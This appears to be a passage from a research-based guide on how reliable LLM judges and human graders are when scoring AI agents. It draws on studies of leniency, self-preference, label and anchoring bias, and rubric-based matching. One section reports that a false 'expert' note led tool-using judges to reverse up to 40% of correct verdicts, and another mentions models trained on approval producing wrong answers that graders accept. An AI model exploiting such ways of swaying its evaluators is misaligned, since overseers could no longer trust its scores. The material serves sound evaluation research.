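*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps hold the connected data of one fictional user. One task is to work out the user's most common route and request a ride along it. GPT-5.4 Mini used the screenshots and the agent's actions and final answer to judge whether each run had succeeded. On 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, its verdict matched a human annotator's 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The published error counts imply that the judge passed 44 of the 52 runs that people passed (a sensitivity of 85%) and failed 70 of the 76 that people failed (a specificity of 92%).

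The researchers had five other models judge the same runs. Kappa was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash and between 0.67 and 0.72 for three of the others, but only 0.51 for GPT-5.4, the larger version of the original judge. GPT-5.4 rejected 27 runs that people had passed and passed only one that people had failed. It may have applied the instruction to pass only "fully and completely" achieved goals more literally than people did. Whatever the reason, a team can't assume a larger model will judge better.

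Only one person graded each run, so the study can't measure how often people would have agreed with one another. The original judge's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 depending on which of the four annotators graded the runs. It was also lower for other agents, at 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. These samples are small, but they suggest that a judge validated on one agent's runs needs to be checked again before it grades another's.

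In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) gave judges the harder task of deciding whether an agent's next action is safe. They cut off recorded runs at a risky decision and had a model write the next thought and action. In one example, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight, but the computer turns out to be running an intensive-care monitor. The judges received an explanation of the risk and decided whether the action avoided it.

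Three people labelled each of 84 actions and agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. The majority verdict of five LLM judges matched the human label on 66 actions, or 78.6%. The researchers deliberately included actions on which the judges were split, so agreement on an ordinary batch would probably be higher.

The published figures imply that all five judges agreed on 38 or 39 of the 84 actions. Their unanimous verdicts matched people's on 97.4% of those actions. On the rest, the majority verdict matched people's only about 63% of the time, not far above the 50% of a coin toss. Agreement among different judges was a good sign that people would agree with them, although it can't reveal mistakes that the judges and people shared.

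Jang and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with the annotators' on single criteria. The two never disagreed about whether the agent had tapped or scrolled as required, but they disagreed on 15% of criteria about what it had reported, such as whether a summary was correct. This suggests that judges do best on visible events, but the evidence is thin. Only 29 criteria were about taps and scrolls, so the true disagreement rate for these could be as high as 10%. The judge and annotators also disagreed on 11.5% of criteria about whether the agent had opened an app, which sounds just as easy to see.

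All these judges date from mid-2026 or earlier, and a team that switches to a newer one has to repeat the tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a judge's release date doesn't predict whether it will be stricter or more lenient than its predecessor. The paper recommends that the team give both judges the same fixed set of outputs from its own field. If the new judge's scores are all higher or lower by a similar amount, the team can recalibrate them. If the new judge ranks the outputs in a different order, the team has to grade its old outputs again. If the new judge no longer separates good outputs from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it.

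### Leniency

A lenient judge passes work that is wrong. Researchers can't detect this from the pass rate alone, because good work also produces a high pass rate. They need outputs that people have already marked as right or wrong, so that they can calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary by the project's group at the National University of Singapore, the judges recognised more than 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback.

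As in the earlier example of 100 agent runs, accuracy hides this when most outputs are good. If 90% of the feedback is correct, a judge with these rates is right 89% of the time, while a program that passes everything is right 90% of the time.

A majority vote among such judges barely helps. If 14 judges erred independently and each caught a quarter of the wrong outputs, a majority of at least eight would object to only about 1% of those outputs. Rejecting an output when at least four judges object would catch 48%. If each judge wrongly rejects 4% of good outputs, the same rule would reject only 0.2% of good outputs.

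Real judges don't err independently, but the rule of four objections still did better than majority voting. Majority voting reduced the largest error in the researchers' estimates from 17.6% to 14.8%, while the rule of four objections reduced it to 2.8%. The right number of objections depends on the judges, though. If several were as strict as GPT-5.4 was on the phone tasks, a threshold of four could reject a lot of good work.

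LLM judges vary in how lenient they are. On the phone tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini made six wrong passes and eight wrong rejections. In the Singapore study, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of wrong feedback of any model (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of correct feedback (83.8%). The task probably matters too. A screenshot often shows whether a booking went through, while a judge of programming feedback has to understand the bug to notice that the explanation is wrong.

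A judge's setup can also make it lenient. Jang and colleagues tried a version that looked at each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any one of them seemed to show it. Every extra screenshot gave this version another chance to mistake something for success. It wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run.

People are not reliably stricter than LLM judges. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, while METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of patches that their own projects had accepted. The testers were approving a machine's requests and the maintainers were reviewing code in detail, which may explain much of the difference. If people only confirm a lenient LLM judge's verdicts, both are likely to pass work that should fail.

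### Preference for the judge's own family

Judges may also favour outputs from their own model or its relatives. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues describe judges' tendency to prefer their own responses. Dietz and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model assigns a high probability to text that resembles its own, and its quality scores partly follow that probability. They also report that at Valence, which offers AI coaching at work, LLM judges rated the coaching as more effective than human assessors did. Valence now uses different models to coach and to grade.

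A judge may give its own model family high scores because that family's outputs are better, so a test for bias needs human grades of the same outputs, or at least grades from an unrelated judge. GPT-5.4 Mini, an OpenAI model, had judged runs by two OpenAI agents, and Jang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash re-grade them. Gemini's pass rate was higher than GPT-5.4 Mini's in all four comparisons, by an average of 3 percentage points.

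Gemini's pass rate for the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.4 Mini's, so Gemini was not consistently the more lenient judge. GPT-5.4 Mini, the OpenAI judge, was stricter than Gemini on OpenAI's agents but more lenient on Anthropic's, the opposite of what we would expect from self-preference.

Shang and colleagues found no clear sign of self-preference either. Their final panel had one judge each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each agent from one of these companies, they replaced that company's judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and measured how much the share of actions the panel called safe changed. The largest change was 2 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. This is good evidence about the panel but weaker evidence about each judge, because one biased vote changes a majority verdict only when the other two judges disagree.

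These results may differ from the earlier findings because of what the judges read. Taps, screenshots and short tool calls contain little prose that could reveal a model's style, while a research report is almost entirely prose. A team that grades reports should still choose a judge from another model family or, as Dietz and colleagues suggest, use several judges and exclude the vote of any related to the system under test.

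### Labels about source and date

Researchers test whether a judge reacts to a label by changing only the label. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older models pairs of answers, with one answer labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. For popular explanations of factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025. For creative writing, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku.

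Some of this is reasonable, since an explanation from 1950 may well be out of date and a person would also hesitate to trust it. A short story doesn't go out of date in that way, so the effect on creative writing is better evidence of bias.

The judges also had to explain each choice, and the researchers counted how often the explanations mentioned the label. On the factual questions, four of the six judges never mentioned the date. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned it about half the time but favoured the newer answer just as strongly as the others. On creative writing, hardly any explanations mentioned it. A reviewer who looks for this bias by reading a judge's explanations will therefore miss most of it.

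The judges' preferences also depended on the text's labelled source, with "expert" favoured most, followed by "human", "LLM" and unknown origin.

People share part of this ranking. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people and LLM judges the same information, labelled sometimes as human-written and sometimes as AI-generated. Both trusted it more with the human label. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label. The models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the processing of the rest, was denser on the label than on the content, especially with the human label. The models were also less certain of their verdicts with the AI label.

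The evidence that the label caused the verdict comes from changing the label while keeping the text the same. The similarity between gaze and attention is suggestive, but neither proves causation. Sun and Wu's team cautiously suggests that models may learn to rely on the label from training on human preferences. If so, collecting more preferences of the same kind would not remove that reliance.

A separate study of health information by Sun, Ma and colleagues shows that labels can mislead people. In a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40, participants trusted text written by an LLM more than text written by people, but trusted text labelled as human-written more than text labelled as AI-written.

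*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people more than LLMs when both judged whether arguments contained fallacies. Having a person check an LLM judge's verdict therefore doesn't fix this bias if the person sees the same label. Removing the label protects both, and has almost no downside unless the source or date is part of what they have to grade.

### Judges that have seen an earlier score

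LLM judges often see earlier verdicts. When an agent revises a report after a failed attempt, the software may give the judge the old score along with the new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the grading rules. In another, they were also told that the text was a revision and given an earlier score below 4, which the researchers had drawn at random. Repeated runs brought the total to 192,000 attempted evaluations.

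Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted fell by 22 percentage points. Scores for code review changed least, perhaps because the judge can check a claim about code against the code itself.

This differs somewhat from the anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman described, in which a higher number pulls estimates higher. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its average score from 5.00 to 4.36 when told of an earlier score, and it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. It seems to have reacted to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. On a summary, the size of the earlier score did matter. Telling the judge to disregard earlier scores removed the effect of their size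 but not the overall drop, which stayed at about 0.46 points. Asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger.

The researchers also used 441 advertising messages that people had sorted into three classes by whether they complied with the rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it didn't see the older model's label and 11.3% when it did. For each of the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly without a label. It switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 of those 167 (10.2%).

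When GPT-4.1 would otherwise have disagreed with the visible label, it adopted the label about 46% of the time if the label was another model's real mistake, and 8% of the time if it was a random wrong one. These rates use the same formula as the earlier ones for human reviewers, so the two can be compared. The messages also differed, so the label may not explain the whole gap. The TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels showed a similar pattern, deferring in borderline cases and resisting obvious errors. If people and LLM judges both accept plausible mistakes, showing one the other's verdict will mostly preserve the mistakes that are hardest to find.

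### A false note to a judge that can check

Judges with tools might resist such influence because they can run the code or query the database themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on agent runs from five datasets. Each judge graded a run three times without a hint, then three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The correct verdicts came from programs that independently checked the results.

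The note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge opened the database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but still failed the run because the expert had supposedly failed it.

A panel of three models compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run to classify what had gone wrong. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges being tested. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals were like the database case, in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The smaller judges more often stopped searching early or invented evidence. The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. This may be because difficult runs take longer to check and leave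 more room for doubt, rather than because investigating made the judges more suggestible.

A confident claim influenced the judge more than a request to check something, and a claim attributed to an expert influenced it more than one attributed to another LLM judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, such comments more easily led a judge to fail good work than to pass bad work.

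The note also helped the judge correct some errors. In the cases Claude Sonnet 4.6 had judged wrongly without the note, the note was right, and the model switched to the correct verdict in 30% of them. In the cases it had judged correctly, it switched to the wrong verdict in 18%. Adding an instruction to distrust any earlier review cut the harmful switches to 5%, but also cut the helpful ones to 12%.

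That instruction helps if the judge alone is right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the note, and hurts if it is right less often. If the judge alone is right in 80 of 100 such disagreements, the note makes 14 of its correct verdicts wrong and corrects 6 others, a net loss of about 8, and the instruction reduces the loss to about 2. If the judge alone is right in only 50, the note brings a net gain of 6, and the instruction reduces the gain to between 3 and 4.

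A good reviewer's opinion is therefore worth having, but putting it in the judge's prompt is a poor way to use it. If the reviewer and the judge grade separately, the team keeps both grades and can look at the evidence where they differ.

### When the system uses its own judge

Evaluation is circular when the system under test uses, or resembles, the model that grades it. Dietz and colleagues evaluated 60 search systems with an LLM judge called Umbrela. When they sorted the systems' results by Umbrela's own grades, this circularity reduced the judge's rank correlation with human grading from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems the correlation was only 0.44, which means that Umbrela and the people ordered 28% of pairs differently.

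Scores based on Umbrela's grades were far too high. On a measure of how well a system puts the best documents first, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

Umbrela was a decent judge, and people rated the results higher when they were sorted by its grades. But the sorting also moved every document that Umbrela had overrated to the top, where it counted most, and Umbrela then overrated those documents again.

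An agent that checks its own drafts creates the same problem. Suppose it writes reports on the semiconductor shortage until an LLM judge passes one. Half of its drafts are good, and the judge passes 95% of good drafts and 25% of bad ones. For every 100 drafts, about 47 good ones and 12 bad ones pass, so 79% of the reports it submits are good, up from 50% without the check. But if the team grades the submitted reports with the same judge, and the judge repeats its verdicts, the pass rate will be 100%.

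Human grading can become circular in a similar way. When Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, graders accepted more of the models' wrong answers, because training had favoured answers that graders tend to approve. The remedy in both cases is a grader whose verdicts have not shaped the system. Human assessors filled this role for the search systems. A model trained on quick human approval could be graded by a program that runs its code, or by an expert with enough time to check its sources.

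### Why shared errors matter

As with a majority vote among people, two graders help each other only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose a person and an LLM judge each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of reports. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of reports. If they err on exactly the same reports, both are wrong on 20%. In between, the share depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

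share on which both are wrong = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Wrong verdicts among those they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If a third person settles every disagreement correctly, the only errors left are those where both graders were wrong. The final verdicts are then 96% correct in the first row and 80% correct in the last, which is no better than using one grader alone.

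Little is known about how strongly the errors of people and LLM judges correlate in practice. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the automatic check missed 11.0%. By a rough calculation, both would have missed 9.5% if their errors were independent. The actual share was 10.4%, only slightly more. But that share could not have exceeded the 11.0% that the check missed, and the testers missed so many commands that even independent errors would have come close to that limit. The test is therefore weak evidence about more attentive people.

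LLM judges probably share more errors with one another than with people. In the study of phone agents, excluding GPT-5.4, kappa was 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of judges and 0.67 to 0.79 between judges and people. Either the judges made the same mistakes, or some of the human labels were wrong and the judges agreed on the right answer. Each run had only one human label, so the data can't distinguish these explanations. Until a team knows which applies to its own judges, it should not count three agreeing models as three independent opinions.

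To estimate how often a person and an LLM judge make the same mistake, a team needs to examine their disagreements and also have someone else thoroughly check a random sample of reports on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict. If the two graders are each 80% accurate, checking 100 such reports would reveal about 6 errors if their mistakes are independent and 20 if they always coincide. The checker needs better evidence than the graders had, such as the full text of each cited source, or they may make the same mistake.

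### What to give to each

LLM judges are best suited to reading every step of every run and answering specific questions about it, such as whether the agent called the tool it claimed to have used or whether a booking went through. People can't do this at scale. Judges still make mistakes on such questions, but a person can quickly check their answers against the record. It is harder to verify whether a summary is fair or whether an action was safe in its context, so a single judge's verdict on these questions deserves less trust. On safety, disagreement among judges from different companies was a much better sign that a case needed human review than any single verdict.

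People should grade without seeing the judge's verdict and spend their time on questions that depend on interpretation. They should also grade some outputs that the judge passed without flagging uncertainty, because a lenient judge's worst errors are among them. If people see only the outputs that the judge rejected, they can correct wrong rejections but can't find the failures it missed. A random sample of blind grades also lets a team correct an agent's overall score for the judge's bias.

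Neither the human grader nor the LLM judge should see information that would bias both. Before grading, the team can remove model names, earlier scores and reviewers' notes. The judge that grades the final test should also be unavailable to the agent while it drafts, and to anyone tuning the agent's prompts to raise its score.

Some errors will remain because the output looks right to any reader, as when a cited source is real but doesn't quite support the claim. Replacing one reader with another won't help much with these errors. Graders need something to compare the output with, such as the cited passage, the result of running the code, or a reference answer an expert wrote beforehand.

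## People write the criteria and a machine matches them

When an expert writes the criteria and a matcher checks the work against them, the expert doesn't see a machine verdict, so they can't anchor on it or rubber-stamp it. For the reports on the semiconductor shortage, one expert might write twenty requirements, and the matcher would look for them in all 5,000 reports. But any mistake in the criteria affects every report, and the matcher also makes mistakes.

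### From TREC's nuggets to automated matching

The method is older than LLMs. In 2003, TREC assessors used it to grade answers to questions that asked for a definition. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) quotes Ellen Voorhees's description of the procedure. An assessor first listed nuggets, meaning facts that a response either clearly contained or did not, and marked as vital those that a good response had to contain. The assessor then read every response and ticked off the nuggets it contained. According to Dietz, the cost of this second step kept the method from spreading.

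TREC revived it in 2024 for systems that search a document collection and have an LLM write an answer of up to 400 words. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The nugget that they exchanged slaves for firearms was vital, while the nugget that they grew wealthy from the trade was "okay", meaning useful but not essential. Matching depends on meaning, so an answer can contain a nugget without sharing any words with it. LLMs can now do this matching, leaving people to write the list.

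### Dietz's annotation tool

Dietz built a prototype that helps experts write nuggets but does not let the LLM suggest what matters. The expert first reads outputs from the systems under test, in random order and without the systems' names. In the paper's example about avocados, the expert highlights a sentence about how the industry in Mexico has attracted criminal groups and law-enforcement issues, and adds the note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".

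The LLM then turns the highlight and the note into a question in a standard form. In this example, the question is how rising global demand for avocados has contributed to more criminal activity and law-enforcement challenges in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording.

Next, a "Check Impact" button shows which outputs the matcher marks as answering the question. It displays the matching quotes, graded from 1 (only touches on the topic) to 5 (full coverage). A question that no output matches may be too specific, and one that every output matches won't separate good outputs from mediocre ones. The expert can also see whether the matcher finds the sentence that inspired the nugget.

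The expert also labels each nugget "must have", "should have" or "avoid". An output that lacks a must-have nugget is unacceptable, and an avoid nugget describes something wrong or off-topic that should lower the score. After the matcher has processed all the outputs, the expert inspects the resulting ranking of systems. The expert can change the weights of the categories or look at one nugget on its own, and should check that low-ranked systems leave out useful information.

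Dietz argues that this design avoids anchoring because the expert always highlights text or writes a note before the machine contributes, and so has no machine opinion to defer to. That is plausible, but without a user study nobody knows whether two experts would produce similar lists, or whether their lists would be better than edited machine drafts.

The machine also still has some influence on the criteria. The LLM drafts each question, and an expert in a hurry may accept wording that changes the meaning of the original note. An expert who sees the matcher's grades may also start writing criteria that the matcher can detect instead of the ones that matter. In the last step, if the expert adjusts the weights until the ranking looks right, the ranking is no longer independent evidence for the expert's impression. A team can limit this by fixing the weights before it tests any new agent.

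### What annotators see while they write

The tool shows experts system outputs because people can recognise a good response more easily than they can list everything it needs. Research on criteria drift supports this, since graders work out their standards by grading. But an expert is unlikely to highlight a fact that every output leaves out. Hiding the systems' names prevents favouritism but doesn't solve this problem.

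The TREC assessors of 2003 wrote their nuggets from source documents they had judged relevant, which can reveal such gaps but takes much more reading. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria from the task alone and infer unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The annotators saw no responses at this stage, so that they couldn't tailor a criterion to one. The researchers spot-checked the criteria on responses only afterwards.

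An expert could combine these approaches by writing a first list from the task and then extending it while reading outputs. If the tool records where each nugget came from, the team can later check whether the nuggets taken from outputs favour the systems that produced those outputs.

### Criteria written by models

Models can write criteria too, but the results are worse. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses and asked LLM judges to pick the response people preferred in each. The judges were about 58% accurate with criteria they wrote themselves, and criteria written by people raised this by 27 percentage points. The researchers had chosen hard pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap on ordinary outputs is probably smaller. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes model-written criteria as broadly sensible but generic and under-specified,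 and reports that criteria written by people for the specific question helped judges most.

Machine-written criteria do better at ranking whole systems. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM summarise each relevant document, write questions and answers from the summary, and merge duplicates. A trained model then selected the 20 most important questions. Rankings based on these questions and answers had a tau of 0.734 with rankings based on human-written ones, so the two disagreed on about 13% of pairs of systems. Against rankings for which people had also done the matching, tau was 0.505, so they disagreed on about a quarter of pairs.

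### Do drafts anchor the people who edit them?

Having a model draft the criteria and a person edit them saves time, but the person may then anchor on the model's criteria instead of its verdicts. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with writing the criteria by hand, using the 2024 TREC data. For 20 questions, NIST assessors wrote the criteria, called nuggets, themselves, which took about 2.5 hours per question. For another 36, GPT-4o drafted 30 nuggets from the relevant documents, and the assessors added, deleted and merged nuggets until they were satisfied, which took about an hour. In both conditions, the assessors then matched the nuggets by hand to answers from 45 system runs.

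The edited lists averaged 14.1 nuggets and the hand-written ones 13.7. The assessors therefore cut the drafts by about half, which, like the hour they spent, suggests that they did not simply approve them. But deleting nuggets is easier than adding them. An assessor anchored to the draft would fail to add what was missing from it, and the study does not report how many nuggets the assessors added.

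The rankings give some indirect evidence. The researchers also ran a fully automatic version, in which GPT-4o both wrote and matched the nuggets. Its ranking of the 45 runs had a tau of 0.887 with the human ranking from edited drafts, but only 0.727 with the human ranking from hand-written nuggets. Part of the difference arises because the hand-written nuggets covered fewer questions, since tau fell to 0.826 when the researchers used only 20 of the questions with edited drafts. The remaining drop, from 0.826 to 0.727, is equivalent to disagreement on another 5% of pairs of runs.

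Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have anchored the assessors. The gap could also arise because the two conditions used different questions, or because GPT-4o wrote both the drafts and the automatic nuggets. Lists from the same model will look alike even if the editors did their job well. A proper test would have different assessors prepare lists for the same questions, some by hand and some from drafts, and count the important facts that appear only in the hand-written lists. Until someone runs that test, an easy precaution is to have the expert write down a few essential facts before opening the draft.

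### How well the matcher matches

Pradeep and colleagues also automated only the matching and kept the nuggets that people had edited. For single questions, the average tau with the fully human ranking was 0.662, compared with 0.490 when GPT-4o had written the nuggets as well. About 17% of pairs were in the wrong order, down from about 25%. Having people work on the criteria therefore helps most when a team wants to know how its agents did on a particular task, though a 17% error rate is still high for anyone trying to find out why an agent failed.

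The study's confusion matrices show where people and the matcher disagreed. Both labelled each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by each answer. The main score counts only full support, and on that basis the published figures imply the following:

| Who found full support | Edited drafts | Hand-written nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| Person and matcher | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| Only the person | 11.8% | 11.5% |
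| Only the matcher | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 61.0% | 63.9% |

Measured against the assessors' judgements, the matcher had a sensitivity of 67% on the edited LLM drafts and 66% on the hand-written nuggets, with specificities of 95% and 96%. It missed about a third of the nuggets that the assessors found but rarely reported one that they did not. The similar results for both kinds of list suggest that having an LLM draft the nuggets does not make them easier for an LLM to match.

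Whether the LLM was stricter than the assessors depends on how one counts partial support. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that it was stricter, but on the edited drafts it chose "partial support" in 19% of cases and the assessors in 7%. If partial support counts as a match, the LLM found nuggets in 46% of cases and the assessors in 42%, which makes the LLM look more lenient. For example, one answer about the triangular trade said that African rulers received "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe", and GPT-4o labelled this as only partial support for the nugget about exchanging slaves for firearms. A team should decide how to count partial support before it compares agents. It should also have two people match some outputs, because one assessor's labels were the only standard in this study.

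### What matching errors do to a score

Like a judge's errors in pass rates, matching errors make agents look more alike than they are, and the same formula applies. Let *c* be the share of the listed nuggets that an agent's reports really contain. If the matcher has sensitivity *s* and specificity *f*, then

observed coverage = *cs* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)

The first term counts the nuggets that are present and found, and the second those that are absent but reported anyway. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.95, and two agents cover 70% and 50% of the nuggets:

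first agent: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645

second agent: 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.475

The true gap of 0.20 has shrunk to 0.17 because the matcher multiplies every gap by *s* + *f* − 1, which is 0.85 here. For the TREC matcher, where *s* and *f* are 0.67 and 0.95, the factor is 0.62 and the gap shrinks to about 0.12. If chance variation between reports stays about the same, a team using the TREC matcher needs about 2.6 times as many reports to detect the difference as it would with perfect matching. With the better matcher, it needs about 1.4 times as many.

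If the matcher has the same error rates for both agents, their expected order doesn't change. The order can change if one agent writes in a style that the matcher judges more accurately. Suppose the first agent covers 60% of the nuggets and the second 55%, but the matcher's sensitivity is 0.80 for the first and 0.95 for the second. With a specificity of 0.95 for both, the observed scores are 0.50 and 0.545, so the second agent ranks higher despite covering fewer nuggets. Evaluators should therefore measure matching errors separately for each agent.

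A matcher needs particularly high specificity on avoid nuggets because few outputs contain what they describe. If 5% of reports make a certain false claim, the better matcher correctly flags 4.5% of all reports and wrongly flags 4.75%, so more than half of the penalties would be undeserved. A person can check the flagged passages quickly, and 5,000 reports would produce about 460 of them per avoid nugget.

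### Reference answers

When a question has one correct answer, an expert can write out the whole answer instead of a list of nuggets. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had three analysts label each answer as correct or incorrect. LLM judges graded the answers without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. The judges graded answers one at a time and also picked the correct one from pairs. The table gives the kappa between the judges and the analysts for two of the models.

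| Judge | Reference | Single answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Its own answer | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Human-written | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The paper's best-known result is that the small Qwen model with human references judged single answers better than GPT-4o with its own references. It did not beat GPT-4o on pairs of answers. Human references helped most when the judge couldn't answer the question itself. On pairs from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.14 with its own answer as the reference and 0.80 with a human reference.

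Giving a judge a wrong reference answer is worse than giving it none. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning references in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement (kappa) between judges and analysts was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one, because the wrong reference led judges to reject many correct answers.

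A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On the same questions, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had confirmed them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking an answer takes less time than writing one, and each new finance question with its answer had taken about an hour to write. But the checker sees the machine's answer first, so the method suits questions on which an expert can clearly prove an answer right or wrong. Judges were also more favourable to their own mistakes when their own answers were used as references.

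Like the judge, the analysts who labelled the answers could see the human references. If a reference contained an error, the analysts and the judge could both have followed it, and their agreement would have looked like accuracy. The risk is small here because the researchers had each reference for the new finance questions checked at least twice, but it would be serious for questions without a clear answer.

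### Expert rubrics for agent tasks

Most agent work has no single correct result, so experts write rubrics with many separate requirements. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of writing tasks, an LLM judge's preferences matched those of 36 expert annotators 88% to 92% of the time with a rubric and 72% to 78% without one.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) applied the idea to a much longer task. Agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code from scratch. For each paper, the researchers and one of its original authors wrote a rubric in the form of a tree. The top node is the requirement that the core contributions have been reproduced. The branches divide this into smaller and smaller outcomes until each leaf is a pass-or-fail requirement that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. The smallest rubric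 has 94 nodes, including branches and leaves, and the largest has 2,551.

Every node above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has two contributions, and the first counts twice as much as the second. If an agent meets three of four equally weighted requirements for the first and one of two for the second, its score is (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 3 = 67%. The weights reflect how important a result is, not how hard it was to achieve.

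Each leaf also covers only one kind of evidence: whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. An agent can therefore earn credit for sensible code that never ran. When the researchers scored only the code, those scores correlated weakly with the full scores, at 0.48 for one model.

An LLM judge grades each leaf separately after reading the paper, the rubric and the ten files that seem most relevant. On attempts that people had also graded, the chosen judge, o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It cost about $66 per attempt, while a larger model, o1, reached 0.84 for $830. Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours.

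Writing the rubrics took the most work. Each took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write them. Writing a rubric like this takes more work than grading a single attempt by hand, so it is worthwhile only when a team uses it repeatedly. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses only 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and adds expert assessments to the judge's prompt as examples.

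#### One requirement at a time, or all at once

Researchers disagree on whether the judge should check one requirement at a time, as in PaperBench. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared this with giving the judge the whole expert rubric in a single call. One test used 48 written answers on biology with up to 22 requirements each. Another used 70 runs in which agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table shows how far the judges' grades were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scale.

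| Judge | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, item by item | DNA orders, whole rubric | DNA orders, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

All five judges matched the experts more closely on the DNA orders when given the whole rubric at once. The three smaller models did better on the biology answers when given one item at a time, perhaps because they lose track of long lists. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, and all five models are now old.

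The study also had an LLM split general rubrics into new sub-criteria, which made the results worse. On a test of whether models had complied with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. The machine-written criteria may have been as much of a problem as the splitting.

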